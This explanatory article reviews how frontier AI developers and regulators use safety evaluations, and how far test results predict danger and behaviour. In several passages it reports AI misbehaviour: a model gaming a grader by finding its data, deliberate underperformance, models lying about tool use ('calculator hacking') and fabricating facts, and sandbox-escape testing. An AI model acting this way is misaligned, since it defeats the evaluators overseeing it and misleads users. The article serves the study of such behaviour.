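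Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, says the risk reports improve transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. It considers honesty about constraints better than commitments a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The change also makes it harder for outsiders to catch a breach, because anyone can see whether a company ignored a fixed threshold, while the company itself decides whether its argument is strong.

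### The threshold for AI research

The fourth threshold, for AI research, has been the hardest to apply. Under the policy, it is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects two normal years of AI progress in a single year. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, so two years of progress in one would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

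The doubling also has to hold relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the change, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded cases where AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace is flat or slowing because of other factors. Anthropic said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It made the revisions public and gave sensible reasons for them, but they mean it was still deciding what to measure while it was reporting results.

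The August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the report's section on automated R&D with access to a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed by then.

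In its next assessment, of Anthropic in October, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that the threshold already seemed to have been crossed. Like the interval for Mythos 5.2, METR's range includes 2, so people with much the same evidence could reasonably disagree about whether it had been.

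Anthropic relied on expectations when it declared the threshold met in its November filing. Zinner explains the case for this approach. Benchmarks lag behind research, so by the time they show faster progress, the work that produced it is already over. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. Anthropic kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models, and didn't specify in the filing which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

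Crossing the threshold doesn't stop a release, but it triggers plans that include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development that other AI models search for signs of trouble, and systematic checks of how Claude behaves. Anthropic must also get at least one external review whenever a risk report covers such a model and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. It is unclear whether any current model counts as past the threshold, since the declaration was about future models.

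### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the "High" level needed adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needed them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and made recommendations, and the company's leaders made the decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) and a review at each step from research to staff use to release.

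Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Under the September 2025 version, reaching a level led to a review of the safety case before an external launch. At both companies, a test result could trigger extra safeguards and scrutiny, but people inside the company judged whether the safeguards were enough.

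*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published frameworks of twelve developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, for a policy it has since rewritten. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

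Several of the weaknesses they found affect how developers turn a score into a decision. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. Some developers measured their risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to slip across the industry.

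The low totals should be read with some caution. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement, that a company's practice may differ from its documents, and that AI risk management is young compared with the industries they used as a model. But vague wording is a problem even if a company behaves well, because outsiders can't tell in advance what the company would do after a bad test result, or afterwards whether it did what it had promised.

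### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act turns some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks (broadly, the most capable ones) must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce those risks. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers. It can also evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

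Companies can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing risk. The Code calls for rigorous evaluations and defines rigour much as measurement specialists do. Internal validity means a result is true of the test setting and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. External validity means the result is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions.

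These standards are demanding, particularly external validity, but the Code doesn't set a pass mark for them. It also doesn't specify how much access outside testers should get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code calls for "appropriate" access, information and time, and that this may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Code doesn't describe concretely what any of these would involve.

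### China's pass marks

China's rules are much more specific. A technical document from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, requires providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the service's answers must be acceptable. Two other banks test refusals. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Providers use the document in the security assessments they submit to regulators before launching a service publicly.

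Using the two refusal tests together avoids the problem with counting refusals alone. A sample of 1,000 questions is also large enough to make the 90% pass mark fairly precise. If the questions are independent, a service that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would still pass in about one attempt in six, but one that does so 85% of the time would almost never pass.

Validity is a harder problem because much of the list concerns banned political content, discrimination, commercial violations and the rights of individuals. A service could pass comfortably and still be able to help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The scores determine whether a service complies with China's content rules, but they are weak evidence about the dangers that Anthropic's thresholds address.

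### Rules in the United States

California and New York instead require developers to disclose what they do. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report on their models. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework. Neither law sets a score that a model must reach. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say that what legally counts as a violation is unclear. The fines give developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write commitments that are hard to violate.

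A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that the result is licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without that information, it is hard for outsiders to judge how test results affected the withdrawal or the return, let alone whether the tests were sound.

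Executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document that President Trump unveiled. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The document signalled that there would be no regulation for now, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

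Bills in Congress would give test results more influence over whether a model is released. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December, describes three proposals that would set up evaluations under a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three is law, but if one passed, the tests' error rates would matter more than they do now, because a false alarm could keep a harmless model off the market and a missed danger could lead the government to approve a dangerous one. Writing particular tests into law could also make them harder to replace.

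### Time and access for outside testers

Outside testers could correct some weaknesses in company testing, but they often have little time. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and calls for evaluators to disclose the conditions they worked under. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, made such a disclosure about OpenAI's Astra model. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing before the release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule, then got only four days. According to the disclosure, AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

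Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluator Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

When an evaluation is short, finding no dangerous ability is weaker evidence than finding one. A dangerous ability found in four days is still a valid finding, but testers who find nothing may have run out of time to fix faulty tests, design new ones or learn how to get the best out of the model. Readers can take this into account only if the tester discloses the conditions, as SecureBio did.

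Outside testers are limited by access as well as time. Most have black-box access, meaning they can send the model requests and read its answers but can't examine its internal workings. Deeper access would let them record the probabilities the model gives to different words, which makes measurements less noisy, or train the model further to see what it could do. Testers who have to wait for the public release are worse off, because safeguards can hide the model's abilities and usage limits can prevent them from running enough trials.

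Companies have real reasons to limit access. A tester could leak trade secrets or learn how to get around a model's filters, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably deal with these problems through methods other industries already use, such as restricted accounts, audit trails, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the schedules are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

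### How independent are the outside testers?

Testers who depend on a company for access may hesitate to offend it. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. The consulting firm Accenture has a commercial conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and NPR found that the two companies' press releases didn't address the potential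 conflict.

Contracts can also limit what testers publish. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's case on sabotage. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say its comments didn't change their conclusions. For the later work on AI research, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted information.

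Anthropic used that right extensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster and reveal commercial secrets. The first concern is serious because faster progress elsewhere is part of the risk that METR was assessing. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement much as it relies on Anthropic's, though METR has less of a stake in the answer.

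The policy sets stricter terms for compulsory external reviews. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have relatives, partners or housemates there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer. Anthropic must share the report and may redact it only for legal reasons, and reviewers may publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential details. Eligible reviewers may be hard to find because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

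## Do tests of dangerous abilities measure the danger?

To justify releasing a model, a developer has to draw a conclusion about harm from its test scores. Outsiders have examined this inference in some detail for AI research, biology and hacking, and in each field the scores supported weaker conclusions than they seemed to.

### AI research: a survey of 16 people

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". It argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to do all the work of Anthropic's own researchers. It also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so a model that couldn't automate AI research probably couldn't automate research in fields such as weapons development either.

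Anthropic's automated tests could no longer support the first step. They were rule-out tests, made up of tasks that a model would need to manage before it could replace a junior researcher, so a model that failed them probably wasn't dangerous in this way. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the top of the scale on most tasks in one suite. On another it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that the suite's designer had set as the threshold for an entry-level researcher. As with its quick biology tests, Anthropic could no longer use the results as evidence of safety, but they weren't clear evidence of danger either. Passing doesn't prove that a model can do a researcher's job, which involves long, vague assignments that are hard to score.

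Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if the company improved the model's tools and scaffold (the software that runs a model, feeds it information and lets it act). Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. Staff said the model couldn't manage itself through a week of ambiguous work and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

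METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined this evidence in the spring. METR saw the survey questions, which Anthropic hadn't published, and found that the lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen that option, even though 40% is not a very low chance.

Five of the 16 had first given a less reassuring answer. Anthropic messaged them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the intended question, although Anthropic told METR that this person was clearly answering a different one. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would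 have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some after a follow-up, and one didn't answer. METR removed the objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the point.

Asking people whether they understood a question is reasonable, but Anthropic asked only those whose answers implied a higher risk. If five people misread the question in a way that made the model look more capable, some of the other 11 may have misread it in the opposite way. METR was more concerned that staff might feel pressure to sound reassuring in a conversation. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the messages.

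The wording of the survey may have had a similar effect. Staff read in its opening line that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the label above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because such judgements had been poorly calibrated in its trials of developers' productivity. Such errors could make a model look better or worse than it is.

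Even a perfect survey would not have fully supported the conclusion because, as METR pointed out, AI could speed up research enormously without replacing researchers. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis, and people only chose the direction, progress might still accelerate enough to be dangerous. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early indicator for other fields, but wanted an explicit argument for this, ideally with evidence from those fields.

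METR concluded that the evidence in the risk report was inadequate, and said that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on that evidence alone. It accepted the rating because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. So Anthropic was probably right in February, but some of the evidence that persuaded METR didn't exist yet.

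METR's recommendations were fairly easy to carry out. It suggested adding an answer option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage, surveying more staff, reporting how long each of them had used the model, and wording the questions neutrally. It also wanted Anthropic to report figures that might give earlier warning, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but didn't use it, and it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

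### What replaced the saturated tests

Anthropic had even less evidence to rely on in April, when it assessed its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, under its rewritten policy. It reported that recent models passed every rule-out test in its AI research suites except one, and it stopped using the suites for its decision.

Anthropic surveyed 18 staff this time. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had with Opus 4.6, but it published the answers without doing so. That fixed one of METR's complaints. But Anthropic then based its verdict mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how the company used the model. Anthropic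 conceded that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for a judgement like this.

Anthropic also introduced a new measurement, which combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. Recent improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on which model Anthropic took as the turning point. Most of that range is above Anthropic's threshold of 2, so the verdict depended on why progress had sped up. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that they had made the key advances without much help from AI. It described this as its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public.

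Saturation affected this measurement too. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its combined score had wide error bars. Pooling many tests makes a score more stable, but it doesn't add questions harder than those already in the tests.

The other main step in Anthropic's argument began with staff estimates that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, and that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. It is plausible that progress speeds up less than productivity, but the calculation relies on staff estimates of the kind METR distrusts and on Anthropic's own estimate of how much extra research effort speeds up progress.

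### Biology: answering questions and doing laboratory work

Biology offers a better check, because researchers can watch whether people with AI help get further in a laboratory. The test scores alone look alarming. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on image-based questions taken from it. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

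People using AI models score much lower than the models do alone. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on the test, novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models at the time scored 55% to 61% alone. It is concerning that novices beat experts, but they scored only about half as high as the models because they didn't know which questions to ask or which answers to trust. Even so, AI helps novices a lot with tasks done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites an experiment on eight sets of biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

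Active Site, a nonprofit, tested whether that advantage carries over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that stand in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

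The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did a little better on single tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. That difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

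Nine successes among 153 people are too few to show that AI doesn't help novices. The researchers had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit anything from a slight hindrance to a sizeable benefit. They do make an enormous benefit unlikely for the models and people in the trial, though one might have expected such a benefit from the test scores alone.

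The trial was also easier than a real attempt. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, some tasks were simpler than the real procedures, and nobody had to combine the steps into a complete process. But participants worked alone on a fixed schedule, and they couldn't study the subject at home or ask anyone for help. One of the trial's two funders was an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

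### Why newer models might do better

It matters why a model that outscores virologists didn't help more in the trial, because different explanations lead to different predictions. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by practising or watching someone else. This is consistent with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a model that writes better instructions will make only a modest difference.

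Another explanation is that participants used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although a photograph can show what has gone wrong. But participants who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more use would have helped.

The models may also have given participants wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of participants' conversations with the models. The models' advice was frequently incorrect, and novices are badly placed to notice errors. The advice became more accurate between the models of mid-2025 and those of 2026.

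The main reason not to apply the result to current models is that inaccurate advice, which was at least one of the barriers, has become a smaller one. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer systems come with specialised biology tools and users are getting better at working with AI. A repeat of the trial might still not find a large effect, because a novice has to carry out good advice by hand, and only another trial can show how often that works.

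According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of complete beginners could therefore find little effect even if AI would greatly help a more realistic attacker.

Anthropic tested better-qualified people when it assessed Mythos Preview, but they only wrote plans and did no lab work. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a known virus, and graders checked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the plan fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete plan, and Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if it was below 1.8. Each group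 had between 6 and 12 people and the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day, so the better result for Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4.6 probably means little.

Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on Anthropic's automated virology exercises, both above the 0.80 mark for notable ability. In the trial with people, it fell well short of such a mark, even though both kinds of test were meant to show whether the model could help someone make a known biological weapon. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold, and again applied its strong filters.

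Laboratory success still isn't the same as danger, because an attacker also needs materials, money, secrecy and a willingness to kill. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts of how much laboratory gains would raise the real-world risk. Forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely, so they expected much of the gain to be lost outside the laboratory. These are guesses by people with a mixed record on this subject. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group in the trial to succeed, both far too high.

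### Hacking: the dispute over Mythos Preview

Tests of hacking ability affected a release more directly. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for hacking, didn't require this restriction.

Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, and reported that Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten attempts. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 0.83, up from 0.67 for Opus 4.6. In a test Anthropic built from flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview reliably turned the flaws into working attacks, which Opus 4.6 had previously done only twice in several hundred attempts. Outside testers found that an early snapshot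 of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

Critics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests without causing a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence for two skills, finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which people in this argument often treated as one. An exploit is code that uses a known flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't.

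The jump in exploit writing was real. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Two problems with the tests had hidden the difference between the models. Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare them were close to saturated. Also, some testers had used an early snapshot of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version.

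Epoch AI couldn't reach a firm conclusion about flaw-finding because no benchmark of that skill was still hard enough. Instead, it counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations, which were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this large rise may have come from more searching, because Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits to use its models, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had credited Mythos Preview with finding.

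The best-known counterexample is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. If few flaws are left, an excellent tool will find about the same number as a good one. The curl case is therefore good evidence that earlier tools were strong, but it doesn't help much in judging how much stronger Mythos Preview is. A fairer comparison would give old and new models the same unexamined code and the same budget.

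Epoch AI judged that the practical gain in finding flaws was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Both save human time, which defenders often lack. Epoch AI also concluded that the abilities weren't just hype, and that wide access to them would force companies to fix flaws much faster. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had raised the alarm in April, described himself as "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

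The UK AI Security Institute reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But the institute couldn't determine whether Mythos Preview could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, as Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit. Anthropic's decision to restrict the model was still reasonable, because many real systems are poorly defended and the best-supported finding was a jump in the model's ability to write exploits, which turn known flaws into attacks.

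### Too little effort and tasks that are too easy

Two opposite errors recur in these tests. One is under-elicitation, where testers don't put enough effort into drawing out what a model can do. In one of Anthropic's AI research tasks, the model has to make a piece of code run faster. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 made it run 190 times as fast, just short of the 200 that Anthropic equates with eight hours of human work. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427, far above the 300 that Anthropic equates with 40 hours. Anthropic also found that a bug had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could take in at once. Fixing the bug didn't change any of Anthropic's earlier conclusions, but it might have if the scores had been closer to a threshold.

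Outside testers face the same difficulty with less time and money. When they tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks, its results were still improving at their limit on how much text it could process and produce, so the score they reported was a lower bound on what the model could do. (A model might also hold back deliberately, which is a separate problem.) Failing to draw out a model's full abilities makes it look safer than it is, which biases the decision towards releasing it with too few safeguards.

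The other error is to use tasks that are easier than the real thing. Anthropic's Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, and almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. The simulated networks had no active defenders. One outside test of AI research ability had an unusually clear goal and quick feedback, which most research lacks. Models can also make a task easier by cheating. In one exercise, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on it. Anthropic excluded those runs. Easy tasks make a model look more dangerous than it is, so they bias the decision towards withholding the model or blocking legitimate users, such as biologists and security researchers.

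The two errors don't necessarily cancel out, because their sizes are usually unknown and differ from test to test. But knowing their direction helps in interpreting a result. A model almost certainly can't do the real task if it fails an easier one after testers have tried hard to help it succeed, and it almost certainly can if it succeeds at a realistic task with little help. Success on an easy task, or failure when testers made little effort, is much weaker evidence. For example, Mythos Preview failed to find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, but this was only mildly reassuring because the testers had used an early snapshot and described their results as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

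## Do behaviour tests predict what a model does after release?

Behaviour tests are easier to check against real cases than tests of dangerous abilities, because released models mislead users and overstep their instructions every day.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. The term also covers capability tests, but the best measurements of the gap concern behaviour. OpenAI published two of them in 2026.

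### Replaying real conversations

Most behaviour tests use prompts that testers wrote, or real prompts that made an earlier model misbehave. Both are useful for stress testing but are a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative they developed at OpenAI.

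The researchers start with recent conversations between users and the model already in service. They pick user messages at random and delete everything that follows each one, and the unreleased model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. For each kind on the list, they finalise the instructions for an AI grader and count the replies it flags. If the grader flags 20 replies in 100,000 as hateful, they forecast the same rate for the released model. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations and compare the actual rates with the forecasts.

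The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, anyone who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, conversations with file attachments, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The results therefore describe ordinary chat, which is probably the easiest kind of use to replay.

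### How good were the forecasts?

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's standard "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had caused trouble before and that cover nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In 13 cases, the real rate of one of these nine kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the standard prompts in 7 (54%).

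Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the two methods gave different answers in only five of them. Simulation was right in all five. If the methods were equally good, one or the other would be right in all five about one time in 16. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where no model had given an unsafe answer to the standard prompts, so the test couldn't have predicted a change in either direction.

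Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale). But assuming that each new model would misbehave as often as the last one would probably give a high correlation too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For example, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts nearly 90 times as often as it gave unsafe help with self-harm.

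Williams and colleagues tested their GPT-5.4 forecasts against that assumption, and the forecasts were no better overall (*p* = 0.66). They came closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The 92% figure also comes only from rates that changed a lot. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so a developer can't limit the simulation to those rates.

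Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how widely the quality varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

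The first forecast would have been very useful, because it showed that a common form of deception was about to triple. The last forecast, for calculator hacking, was wrong by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. The users' requests were the same for the original and redone replies, so any difference had to come from the replay set-up. Most of the largest errors came from that set-up. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the software that serves real users, and they have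 since fixed this. This is plausible, but only forecasts for another release can confirm it.

The timing of the forecasts also matters. The researchers registered their first set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and it didn't beat the standard prompts by a statistically significant margin (*p* = 0.13). After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before they looked at the outcomes. The second set did beat the standard prompts significantly (*p* = 0.006), but the margin shrank (*p* = 0.047) when the researchers corrected an error that had handicapped the standard prompts. They published all three results. They studied the earlier releases only in retrospect.

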